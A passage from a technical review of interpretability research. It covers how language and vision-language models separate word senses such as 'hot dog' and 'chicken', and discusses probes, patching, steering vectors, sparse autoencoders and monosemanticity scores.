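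Simple addition could explain these numbers without a special rule for the combination. Contributions to the scores that enter the softmax add up in the log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)) for a food share s. The shares after each single change, 0.03 and 0.01, have log-odds of about −3.5 and −4.6, and the share after both changes, 0.98, has log-odds of about 3.9. If edibility and petness each added a fixed amount, the cold-dog prompt would have to start at −3.5 − 4.6 − 3.9 = −12, a food share of about six in a million, which would round to 0.00 in Tuomi's table. Each change would then add between 7 and 9, too little to reach zero from −12, but both together would pass it. Tuomi describes the boundary between food and animal as a diagonal in the plane of the two directions, which fits this explanation.

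The edibility and petness directions have a cosine of 0.37. Both subtract the same average for objects, which makes them more alike, so the cosine does not mean that food and pets overlap in the model. If the averages for foods, pets and objects were equally long and at right angles to one another, the cosine would be 0.5. The measured 0.37 is therefore compatible even with food and pets pointing slightly away from each other, as the toy model of superposition predicts for things that rarely occur together.

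The same test on "chicken" would need a different second direction. A live chicken is usually not a pet, so removing petness might do nothing. The animal and food senses more likely differ in whether the chicken is alive, and Tuomi did not build a direction for that.

### Other models and other random seeds

Tuomi repeated the readout in two smaller models with different designs, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Food words appeared at "was" in all three models, starting at layer 5 in Phi-2, layer 12 in Qwen and layer 14 in Pythia. At "dog", comparison with "cold dog" alone gave a clear food word only in Phi-2. Averaging the comparisons with "cold dog", "angry dog", "old dog", "pet dog" and "stray dog" raised the best food word from 17th to 3rd in Pythia and from 60th to 20th in Qwen.

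Tuomi got a clearer result with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states. Tuomi trained one in each model to tell foods such as "steak" from animals such as "poodle", then applied it to the hidden state at "dog".

| Model | Probability of food for "hot dog" | Probability of food for "cold dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.00 |

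The state at "dog" therefore separates the senses in all three models, even where the unembedding gives no clear food word. The same could be true of a captioning model, so a concept vector may represent a specific concept even if its decoded words are incoherent.

These tests lack an important control because the comparison prompts change the adjective before "dog" but never pair "hot" with another animal. Hot things are often food, so a probe might also classify "cat" in "The hot cat was" as food, which would mean it was responding to "hot" rather than to the compound "hot dog". The temperature result makes this explanation less likely for Phi-2's output but does not rule it out for the probes.

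The decoded words depend on the network. Tuomi compared five versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random starting weights, using four contrasts: sentiment, temperature, time and nationality. For the same contrast, two versions' lists of ten top tokens had an average overlap (shared tokens divided by distinct tokens in both lists) of 0.08, or only one or two shared tokens out of ten. Yet each contrast favoured the right concept over its opposite in all five versions. "Hot dog" was not among the four contrasts, but the three larger models show a similar pattern, with "delicious" in Phi-2, "burgers" in Pythia and "flavor" in Qwen. Two captioning models could therefore have equivalent food vectors but quite different word lists.

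The patching and the experiment with edibility and petness used one pair of prompts in one small model. Tuomi chose the prompts by hand, presents the patching as a qualitative trace, and notes that later layers can compensate for a replaced state and hide its effect. The evidence for the order of the steps is fairly convincing for this pair, but it is unknown how often other compounds follow the same path.

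In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tested many more words in three text models with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared the states of each word, such as "bank" or "mouse", in two contexts. In the largest model, the median cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the two states rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.42 in the late layers. If animal and food senses behave the same way, their separation should be clearer in the middle layers than in the last layer, where Parekh and colleagues collected their "dog" states.

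But some of Scott and colleagues' sentences have the problem that made Haber and Poesio drop GPT-2. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the state at "bank" cannot contain information about the river because "river" comes later. Its distance from the state at "bank" in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" can only reflect the preceding words, which differ for reasons unrelated to the sense. Other pairs avoid this problem because the clue comes first, as in one that begins with "The grizzly bear". Scott and colleagues found much smaller distances for reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", but these contain the same words, so the comparison does not remove the effect of different words. An analysis limited to pairs in which the clue comes before the ambiguous word would show how much of the peak in the middle layers reflects meaning.

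### What carries over to models that see

DePALM uses the text model OPT unchanged, so if OPT combines "hot" and "dog" into the food sense the way Phi-2 does, DePALM does too. This alone does not explain the separate "hot dog" concept vector, because the food sense forms at "dog" in Phi-2, and Parekh and colleagues took their states one position earlier. The steps Tuomi traced therefore cannot have supplied any food content to those states.

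A more useful question is whether directions that a model learned from text still have the same effect when the information comes from an image. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested this with vision-language models built on existing text models. In a first demonstration, they took a direction for "red" from the text model Gemma-2-9B and added it to the visual tokens of PaliGemma2-10B, which was looking at a plain yellow-orange picture:

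h′ = h + α v_red.

As the strength α grew, the most likely colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. So the visual tokens and the text share at least part of a colour direction in this model.

Gan and colleagues then made vectors for broader concepts, such as counting and spatial relations. Their best method averaged the states of words that express the concept and subtracted the average state of other words in the same sentences. Adding the spatial vector to the text tokens raised PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy on questions about spatial relations from 76.0% to 83.3%. Adding it only to the visual tokens changed accuracy by −0.7 to +3.3 points in the three models tested. On a test of 150 questions, that is between one fewer and five more correct answers, which could be chance. On pictures of simple shapes, the counting vector raised Idefics3's accuracy from 59.8% to 94.0%.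 But the researchers chose for each dataset whether to add the vector to visual tokens, text tokens or both, so this result does not show that the visual tokens use the text direction.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) provides stronger evidence. In Qwen3-VL, emotion vectors derived from text had a cosine of only about 0.25 with those derived from photographs of faces. Adding the text vectors to the visual tokens still changed which emotion the model reported, almost as strongly as adding the image vectors did. Steering with text vectors also worked in two other models. A cosine of 0.25 is low but far above what two random directions would have in such a large space, and the component the vectors share seems to be enough to steer the model. A food direction derived from recipes and one derived from photographs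 of dishes could therefore have the same function despite a low cosine, so a comparison should also test what each direction does.

Visual training also seems to leave most of a model's knowledge about categories in place. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven pairs of models, each made up of a language model and a vision-language model built on it. They measured how similar concepts are to one another in each model's unembedding, with a method that reflects hierarchies such as dog, mammal and animal. Within pairs, the two models' similarities had correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. In most pairs, the two models also did about equally well on direct questions such as whether a cat is an animal.

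Yet six of the seven vision-language models, all except LLaVA-1.5, were better than their text-only originals at applying this knowledge to written descriptions of scenes. Qin and colleagues conclude that visual training improves the use of the knowledge more than the knowledge itself. They have no causal evidence for this, and the vision-language models had also been trained on more text. For "chicken", the results suggest that animals and foods keep their positions relative to each other in the unembedding, but do not show whether the layers that separate the senses still work in the same way.

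Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, test the separation of senses more directly, using models that both answer questions and draw pictures. They took the hidden state of one word, put it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing", and had the same model draw the result. They tested 20 words with two meanings, using each word once in each meaning in the same sentence, such as a whiskered seal and a red wax seal. A sentence counted as a success only if both pictures showed the intended meaning. Three of the four models succeeded for the equivalent of 15 words and the fourth for 12.5, about twice as many as if the meanings were assigned at random.

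The request contained no other clue to the sense, so the word's own state must have carried that information. In these models at least, textual context separates a word's two meanings before the final answer. Each of the 20 words has two unrelated meanings, though. The animal and meat senses of "lamb" are more alike, so they would be a harder test.

Patching can also set the sense directly. *Follow the Flow* (2025) replaced the token of an ambiguous word in an image generator with a context-free representation of one meaning, and the picture then showed that meaning in 95% of cases. If the prompt gives no clue, several senses can remain active even when only one appears in the picture. *DifFRACT* (2026) found that the prompt "a bat" activated features for the animal, baseball and parties, although the generator drew a flying bat every time. Strengthening the baseball features first added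 a baseball bat to the picture and then mostly replaced the animal with a baseball player.

### When only the image gives the clue

In all of these experiments on word senses, other words or the researchers determined the sense. There appears to be no published patching study in which an image determines it, such as a photograph of a roast next to the bare word "chicken". Benchmarks such as *MUCAR* (2025) test whether models can use an image to resolve an ambiguous expression, but they measure answers, not hidden states.

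The closest patching studies are about conflicts between an image and what the model already knows. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models pictures of oddly coloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. They asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour strawberries usually are, and swapped states between the two runs at the last position before the answer. The answer formed in the second half of the network. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the attention heads were responsible for answers from memory. Switching these heads off changed 68–96% of those answers to the colour in the picture, but affected at most 7.5% of the answers that already followed the picture.

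The picture's information reaches the answer by default, and the model needs extra attention heads to override it. A photograph of a roast might similarly make the model favour the food sense of "chicken" even when the question is about the bird. But the study does not show how an image changes the state of a word, because the picture was the same in both runs and "strawberry" kept its meaning.

Images may also be a weaker clue than words. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) gave models the same unusual fact either as a picture or as a sentence. When the question called for using that fact, the models followed the sentence 73.9% of the time and the picture 45.7%. In a caption, the word "roast" before "chicken" might therefore determine the sense more reliably than the photograph.

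Patching is harder with images because visual information is spread over hundreds of tokens. For this reason, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) swapped the states at all positions together between runs on two versions of a picture, one of which had an altered colour. This changed the models' answers, but it cannot show whether the state of any particular word mattered.

The same approach could test "chicken" if it treated the word separately. The test would show LLaVA-1.5 a hen in one run and a roast chicken in another, follow each picture with "The chicken is", and copy the hidden state at "chicken" from the roast run into the hen run, one layer at a time. The positions would match because every image takes up 576 visual tokens. If the continuation changed from describing a live bird to describing food, the state at "chicken" would contain the sense from the image. If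 it changed only when the visual tokens were replaced, the model would be taking the sense directly from the image when it predicts the next word. In that case, the caption could be right even if the state at "chicken" stayed mixed through every layer.

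## Sparse autoencoders and scores for mixed features

Patching can show that a hidden state matters for the output, but not which features it contains. To find these features, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe a state as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. The state at "chicken" might activate one entry for birds and another for dishes, in which case the state mixes the two senses but each entry represents only one. A single entry might instead be active for both senses, and several groups have proposed scores to detect such entries.

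### From a hidden state to a few entries and back

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector v from the model and computes

z = σ(W_encᵀ (v − b)),
v̂ = W_decᵀ z + b.

The encoder subtracts a constant vector b and multiplies the result by a matrix, which gives one number for each dictionary entry. The sparsity rule σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by the direction of its entry, adds up the results and puts b back. Training adjusts both matrices and b to make the reconstruction v̂ as close as possible to v. In the simplest version σ is the ReLU, and the loss is

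‖v − v̂‖₂ + λ‖z‖₁,

where the second term is the same sparsity penalty as in Semi-NMF. A TopK autoencoder does without the penalty. It keeps the K largest numbers and sets the others to zero, which avoids shrinking the weights that remain.

The two-dimensional example with u_animal = (1, 0) and u_food = (0.6, 0.8) shows why the encoder has its own matrix. If the encoder measured states along these same two directions, the state (1.6, 0.8), one part animal and one part food, would get 1.6 for each. The decoder would then return (2.56, 1.28), which is 60% too long. An encoder that uses (1, −0.75) for animal and (0, 1.25) for food gives the correct weights, 1 and 1. It also gives 0 and 1 for the pure food state (0.6, 0.8). With three directions in two dimensions, no matrix can cancel all the overlaps, so the autoencoder also needs the sparsity rule.

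An autoencoder's dictionary often has tens of thousands of entries, compared with 20 in the "dog" dictionary that Parekh and colleagues built. It covers all kinds of input, so it can show whether "hot dog" and "cake" share a food entry. The autoencoder also computes the weights for a new state in one step, whereas Semi-NMF solves a small optimisation problem each time. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on four vision-language models and found that autoencoders reconstructed the models' vectors better than Semi-NMF with the same number of active entries. Nobody can look through all of such a large dictionary, so researchers depend on automatic scores and labels.

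### Autoencoders for CLIP and LLaVA

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on CLIP's image encoder, using photographs from ImageNet. They used the encoder's state at a position that gathers information about the whole image. This state has 1,024 numbers in the hidden layers and 768 at the output, and the autoencoders' dictionaries had between 1 and 64 times as many entries. With about 20 active entries per image, the autoencoders explained 64–79% of the variance in the states.

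For LLaVA, Pach and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the states of single image patches and inserted it between the CLIP encoder and the connector. They could then change the weight of one entry and pass the altered reconstruction to the language model, which they left unchanged. In one test, they gave LLaVA a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the weight of an entry for pencils, the poem became one about pencils. When they lowered the weight of an entry for knives, LLaVA's description of a cutting board no longer mentioned the knives but still included the strawberries.

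They also ran a larger test, in which LLaVA named the content of a white image in one word while they raised one of 1,000 entries. The average CLIP similarity between the word and the entry's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. A correct class name scores 0.283 on average, so steering closed about two-thirds of the gap. Many entries thus have roughly the effect on the language model that would be expected from their top images.

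### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach and colleagues' score rests on the idea that an entry with a single meaning should be active for similar images. For each entry they rescale the activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A separate image encoder then supplies the cosine similarity s_nm of every two images n and m. With aₙ for the rescaled activation on image n, the score is

MS = Σ_{n≠m} aₙ aₘ s_nm / Σ_{n≠m} aₙ aₘ.

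This is an average similarity in which a pair of images counts more if both activate the entry strongly. The paper's formula divides by the number of pairs, N(N − 1), instead of the total weight. Under that formula, an entry active on 500 of 50,000 images would score close to 0 however similar those images were. The paper reports scores of up to 1.00, which fit only division by the total weight.

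Take an entry that is fully active for two photographs of birds and possibly active for two photographs of dishes. Let the similarity be 0.8 within each kind and 0.2 across kinds. There is one pair of birds, one pair of dishes and four mixed pairs. (The rescaling also requires an image with zero activation, but its pairs have no weight.) If all four activations are 1, the score is

(0.8 + 0.8 + 4 × 0.2) / 6 = 0.40.

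If the dishes have an activation of only 0.1, the pair of dishes has a weight of 0.01 and each mixed pair a weight of 0.1, so the score is

(0.8 + 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) / 1.41 = 0.63.

An entry active only for the birds would score 0.80. A weak food sense therefore lowers the score, but 0.63 is still closer to the score of a clean entry than to that of a fully mixed one.

A rare second sense is hidden in much the same way. With 20 birds and two dishes, all fully active, the score is 0.70. It is also 0.70 for two birds with an activation of 1 and 200 dishes with an activation of 0.1. Here the top two images show birds although dishes account for most of the weight, so a high score does not guarantee that the top images are typical of the entry.

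### Neurons and autoencoder entries compared

Pach and colleagues compared the autoencoders' entries with what they call CLIP's neurons, meaning the individual coordinates of CLIP's states rather than units inside an MLP. The table gives their results for CLIP's output layer, with similarity measured using either DINOv2, which learned from images alone, or CLIP, which also learned from captions.

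| Units | Average (DINOv2 as judge) | Best (DINOv2) | Average (CLIP as judge) | Best (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own coordinates | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder with equally many entries | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Four times as many entries | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 64 times as many entries | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The entries score higher than the coordinates with either judge, even when there are no more entries than coordinates, so the sparsity rule must account for part of the gain. Stricter sparsity raises the average further. In one set of autoencoders, the average was 0.37 with one active entry per image and 0.07 with 50, but the autoencoder with one active entry explained only 31% of the variance. The best entries are active for very similar images, while the averages of 0.12 to 0.19 show that a typical entry is active for fairly varied ones.

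The comparison is probably unfair to CLIP's coordinates because of the rescaling. An autoencoder entry is zero for most images, but an ordinary coordinate varies around some middle value, so a typical image might have an activation of 0.5 after rescaling. Suppose two photographs of hens have an activation of 1 and 998 other images have 0.5. The hen pair then has a weight of 1 out of a total of about 125,000, so the score is almost exactly the average similarity of unrelated images. This would explain why the best and worst coordinates have almost the same score. There was also little reason to expect these coordinates to line up with concepts, just as there was little reason to expect it of the units in the study of coloured shapes. The result does not contradict Cammarata's finding that most MLP neurons have one main function.

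The two judges' scales also differ. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured the average cosine similarity between images in several encoders and found 0.52 in CLIP but 0.07 in DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. Adding a constant to every similarity raises the score by the same amount, so with CLIP as judge, a score of 0.48 is about what an entry active for unrelated images would get.

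Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement using 1,000 pairs of units. For each pair, three people chose the unit whose 16 top images looked more alike. When the score was computed with DINOv2, the majority chose the higher-scoring unit in 56% of cases where the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and in at least 93% where they differed by more than 0.5. The raters looked only at top images, so the study provides little evidence about weak second senses.

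### Scores without an outside judge

Filus and Pokuciński's own score needs no outside encoder. It describes each image by the set of autoencoder entries that are active for it, where "active" means above the entry's average activation in training. For two images with the sets A and B, the similarity is the Jaccard index,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

and an entry's score is the average of J over pairs of images for which the entry is active. A clean entry for birds should often be active together with entries for beaks and feathers, whereas an entry for birds and dishes would have changing company.

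One entry in their DINOv3 autoencoder was active for animals, textures, boats and food. It scored only 0.05 on this measure of coherence, but its MonoSemanticity score was about 0.3, higher than that of a less mixed entry. Across all entries, the two scores mostly agree for DINOv3, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 autoencoders. The correlations for CLIP range from 0.22 to 0.90.

Filus and Pokuciński also tested which score better predicts the effect of deleting entries. They trained a classifier on the entries' activations, removed the entries most important for one class, and measured the drop in accuracy for that class. Among 18 autoencoders for CLIP, the drop after removing four entries correlated at 0.86 with average coherence and at 0.65 with the average MonoSemanticity score. For DINOv3, the MonoSemanticity score predicted the drop slightly better. Coherence therefore seems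 most useful where the outside judge is poor. But a single concept such as "red" could get a low coherence score because it occurs in many settings.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use labelled examples instead. Their score compares how a unit's activations are distributed for each label. With two labels, such as bird and dish, and distributions f₁ and f₂, it is

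D = √(H(M) − ½ H(f₁) − ½ H(f₂)),

where M is the average of the two distributions and H is the entropy in bits. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The table applies all three scores to the example with two birds and two dishes. For coherence, it assumes a Jaccard index of 0.6 within each kind and 0.1 across kinds.

| Score | Dishes at 0 | Dishes at 0.1 | Dishes at 1 |
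|---|---|---|---|
| MonoSemanticity score | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.27, or 0.60 if the threshold is above 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Separability (D) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scores disagree about the weak food sense because they use activation strength differently. Separability is perfect when the dishes have an activation of 0.1, since the activation alone is enough to tell which kind of image produced it. Coherence ignores how strong an activation is once it passes the threshold, so the weak food sense counts either as a full second meaning or not at all.

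Fereidouni and colleagues found that autoencoders reduced sharing between word classes in text models but did not remove it. In Gemma-2-2B, about 38% of the most active units were common to all four word classes they tested, which included nouns and verbs. In an autoencoder with about 16,000 entries, the figure was about 18%.

### Separate entries for images and text

A model that handles images and text may have a food sense in both, and an autoencoder often gives it two entries. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained autoencoders on CLIP and three other models, using vectors for COCO's photographs and captions. For each entry they calculated

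modality score = average activation on images / (average on images + average on texts).

Almost all entries had scores near 1 or near 0, so they were active almost only for images or almost only for text.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, attribute this split to the model's geometry. They trained one autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors and another on its text vectors, then looked for entries that were active for matching photographs and captions. An image entry and a text entry for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine of their directions was only 0.58. Imperfect matching could account for some of this difference, but even pairs with correlations of 0.8 or more generally pointed in somewhat different directions.

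When the image and text directions have a cosine of 0.58, two dictionary entries represent them better than one. The best single entry would point halfway between them and capture (1 + 0.58)/2 = 79% of the squared length of each, while two separate entries would capture all of it. Lee and colleagues prove that separate entries are the best solution when features are very sparse and the dictionary has at least two entries for each concept.

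"Chicken" could therefore have up to four entries, one each for photographs of hens, photographs of roasts, texts about the bird and texts about the meat. It could also have only three, if the two kinds of text shared one. A researcher who looked only at images would then find two unmixed entries and miss the mixed one.

The split also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) used matching pursuit, which picks one entry at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. This produced more shared entries than ordinary autoencoders. A photograph of a zebra and the text "a zebra in the savannah" may activate different entries at first, but later picks converge on shared ones.

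In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) added a small penalty that encourages a photograph and its caption to activate the same entries. Most entries were then active for both, and the variance explained for CLIP fell only from 85.9% to 83.7%. Removing the entries active for only one kind of input hardly changed how well five of six models matched images with texts. The penalty also did not create shared entries in artificial data that contained none.

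Lee and colleagues object that forcing the activations to agree merges directions that differ in the model. Dhimoïla and colleagues find that doing so causes only a small loss. Two dictionaries can thus describe the same vectors about equally well even if one has a single entry for a concept and the other has two. The number of entries for "chicken" would be weak evidence about the model unless several training methods gave the same number.

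### Dog entries in a model that writes

Most studies of the split used models that match images with text. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) instead trained autoencoders on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which writes text about images, and used one dictionary for both image patches and text tokens. An ordinary autoencoder treats every patch separately, so an entry for a hat may also be active on scattered patches of a black suit. Liao and colleagues therefore grouped neighbouring patches that attend to each other. They added one penalty that discourages an entry from being active in many groups and another that encourages the patches in a group to share a few entries.

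They computed the MonoSemanticity score separately for images and text, with the encoder SigLIP 2 as judge. For entries that had both an image meaning and a text meaning, the results at layer 15 were:

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Structured autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Score on images | 0.492 | 0.518 |
| Score on text | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Share of entries with both meanings | 68.1% | 40.4% |
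| Share of these whose two meanings agree | 32.2% | 34.8% |

Liao and colleagues conclude from the ordinary autoencoder's scores that clean concepts are harder to learn for images than for text. But two random texts may be more similar on average than two random images, and the gap between 0.492 and 0.869 is hard to interpret without those two baselines. The same concern applies when comparing scores from CLIP and DINOv2 as judges.

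The structured autoencoder has slightly higher scores but far fewer entries with both meanings. The share of all interpretable entries whose image and text meanings agree (the product of the last two rows) falls from about 22% to 14%. The gain in agreement may therefore come partly from losing the less consistent entries.

Liao and colleagues show four dog-related entries from the structured autoencoder. One is for dogs in general and another for dogs with their tongues out, and both have matching images and text. A third is active for photographs of pugs, but its text meaning is "umpire". The fourth is active for text about Pomeranians, but its image meaning is a city skyline. The last two could each score high on both images and text despite combining unrelated concepts, because neither score compares an image with a text. An entry active for photographs of live chickens and for recipes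 would go undetected for the same reason. Only comparing the two meanings, which Liao and colleagues left to a language model, would reveal the mixture.

Entries with both an image and a text meaning seem far more common here than in the earlier study of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, but the two studies used different models and criteria.

### Labelling an entry with a blank image

The usual way to label an entry is to show its top images to a vision-language model and ask what they have in common. This can pick out the wrong part of the scene. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, give the model a white image instead. While the vision encoder processes it, they add the entry's direction d, multiplied by a strength α, to the state at every position:

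h′ = h + α d.

They then ask the language model to describe a blank picture, so anything in the description must come from the added direction or from the model's own guesses. Random directions of the same length gave much worse labels, which suggests that little of the content comes from guessing.

To test a label, the researchers had an image generator draw it, then compared the entry's activity on the drawings with its activity on random photographs. The numbers below are the probability that a drawing activates the entry more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. The researchers also marked the regions of the top images where the entry was active.

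| Label based on | Gemma 3 | InternVL3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image with the entry added | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top images | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top images with the entry added | 0.838 | 0.833 |

The blank image alone gives the weakest labels, but adding the entry's direction to the top images improves on the usual method. The blank image is most useful for entries that represent backgrounds. The top images of one entry showed birds on flowering branches, and the label based on them described a bird. The label based on the blank image described thin branches with small dark berries.

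Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 entries for which the two methods differed most. In each model, 125 of the 300 had a label about background from the blank image and a label about an animal from the top images. When the researchers hid the inactive regions completely, only 19 to 23 had this mismatch. They chose these entries because the methods disagreed on them, so the error is surely less common among entries in general. Still, an entry for plates or grass could easily get the label "roast chicken" or "hen", and a researcher might then count it as evidence for separate senses.

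A blank image is less suited to finding a mixed entry. If an entry's direction combined birds and dishes, the language model might describe both or only the one it recognised more easily. If it described only birds, testing that label with drawings of birds would not reveal the omission, because those drawings would still activate the entry. One would have to generate pictures of both senses and compare the activations.

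### Where the scores and dictionaries fail

The MonoSemanticity score can miss mixing caused by a shared word if the separate image encoder used to compare the photographs was trained on captions. CLIP learned to place both hens and roasts near the caption "chicken", which may have made the two kinds of photograph more similar in its encoding. If this raised the similarity between kinds from 0.2 to 0.5 in the four-image example, a fully mixed entry would score 0.60 instead of 0.40. DINOv2 is a safer choice for "chicken" because it was trained without captions. No one has measured how much the choice of encoder matters for edible animals.

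Large dictionaries also tend to split one concept into many entries, as with the pug and the dog with its tongue out, and this splitting can raise the score. Only nearly identical images have a similarity close to 1, so the perfect scores in the largest dictionaries probably belong to very narrow entries. When Pach and colleagues trained a dictionary with five levels on photographs of species, the average score rose from 0.06 at the broadest level to 0.24 at the narrowest. An entry for "edible things" would be active for salads, roasts and cakes and might score poorly, although edibility is a single concept and the most important one for separating the senses. Splitting also complicates experiments, because deleting one hot-dog entry may have little effect if ten others remain.

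Rarely used entries are unstable as well. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP 2 vectors from different random starting weights. With the 4,096 entries matched as well as possible, the average similarity between dictionaries was 0.16. For the 512 most used entries, which account for about 99% of the total activation, it was 0.92. The sausage sense of "dog" is much rarer than the animal sense, so its entry could well be among the unstable ones, and finding it in a single training run would be poor evidence that it exists.

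*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most serious criticism. It compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which either the entries' directions or their activation patterns were held to random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding concepts with a classifier that used a few entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Interpretable entries are therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses. A study of "chicken" should run the same tests on a partly random autoencoder and count only the difference between its scores and the trained one's as evidence.

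Finally, a score based on images cannot detect mixing that exists only in text. CLIP's vector for the bare label "chicken" may combine both senses even if every image entry represents only one, and an entry that is active only for text has no images to compare. A judge that compares texts instead may rate a recipe and a farm report as similar just because both contain the word "chicken". The entry would then get a high score whether it represented one sense, both senses or only the word.

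## Telling a shared word from a shared unit for two concepts

A neuron that is active for both "dog" and "hot dog" may represent two concepts or only the shared word, and these responses alone are not enough to tell which. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes such response patterns as weak evidence for any particular mechanism. Ait Hou and Hwa designed a test to measure how much of the overlap comes from the word itself.

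### Crossing words with meanings

The test compares pairs of sentences that share a word, a meaning, both or neither:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) in two sentences | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| Different words | A word and its synonym | Two unrelated words |

The sentences come from SemCor, a collection of 1960s texts in which people labelled the sense of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 words (156 nouns and 251 verbs), each with two clearly different senses and at least five sentences per sense. They ran the sentences through nine text-only models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, including GPT-2, BERT and LLaMA-2. They recorded the activations of the MLP neurons in every layer at the chosen word, then calculated the cosine similarity between the activations for each pair of sentences. Two other measures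 of overlap put the four conditions in the same order.

The lexical contribution ratio summarises the four average overlaps:

R = (M_word − M_meaning) / (M_both − M_neither),

where M_word is the overlap for pairs that share only the word, M_meaning for those that share only the meaning, and so on. With invented overlaps of 0.80 for both, 0.50 for the word, 0.35 for the meaning and 0.10 for neither, the ratio is

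(0.50 − 0.35) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.21.

If a shared word adds w to the overlap and a shared meaning adds m, the ratio R is (w − m)/(w + m). It is 0 when the two contribute equally, 1 when only the word contributes, and negative when meaning contributes more. The word's share of the overlap is (1 + R)/2, which is about 61% in the example, not 21%.

The formula for the share assumes that the contributions of the word and the meaning add up. In the example, the word adds 0.40 and the meaning 0.25 to the baseline of 0.10, which predicts 0.75 for pairs that share both, slightly less than the actual 0.80. In the models, the difference between the predicted and actual values was below 0.04.

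### The word's contribution to the overlap

Sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning in all nine models. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, overlap averaged over all layers was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. GPT-2's ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87% to 65%.

Part of this could be due to word order, since GPT-2's activations at "bank" cannot reflect clues that come later. But BERT and ELECTRA use the words on both sides, and their ratios also stayed above zero, with minimums of 0.21 and 0.25, so word order is not the whole explanation.

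Most of the effect probably starts with the word's input vector. Ait Hou and Hwa also calculated the ratio for these vectors and got 0.71 for GPT-2. They conclude that the model does more than inherit the overlap, because the first layer's ratio is higher, at 0.74. But the ratio falls to 0.63 in the second layer, and in BERT and ELECTRA the first layer's ratio is lower than the input vectors'. The simpler interpretation is that the input vector carries the word's identity and context gradually adds to it.

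The comparison also favours the word, since two uses of "bank" match exactly while synonyms match only roughly. The data contained a synonym for only 251 of the 407 words. If better synonyms raised the overlap for shared meaning from 0.35 to 0.50 in the example, the ratio would be zero. Ait Hou and Hwa also calculated a ratio that needs no synonyms,

(M_word − M_neither) / (M_both − M_neither),

which is 0.57 in the example. In the models it followed a similar course through the layers. This confirms that a shared word produces considerable overlap, but it does not show that a shared meaning produces less.

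Cosine similarity can understate how well a model separates two senses of a word, so a high overlap does not mean that the model confuses them. Scott and colleagues found that a model's predictions for two uses of a word differed most in the final layers, even though its states for the two uses had become more alike again there. Patching showed that these late states still determined the predictions.

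### Removing the word from the activations

Ait Hou and Hwa also tried to locate the word's contribution. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activations for a synonym from those for the word, then used PCA to find the main directions among the differences. Removing 20 of these directions, less than 1% of the dimensions, lowered the ratio by 37% in GPT-2 (from 0.65 to 0.41) and by 51% in Pythia-1B (from 0.59 to 0.29). They describe these percentages as the reduction in the gap between word overlap and meaning overlap, but by their own figures that gap shrank by 61% and 66%. When they removed 50 directions, shared meaning produced more overlap than the shared word.

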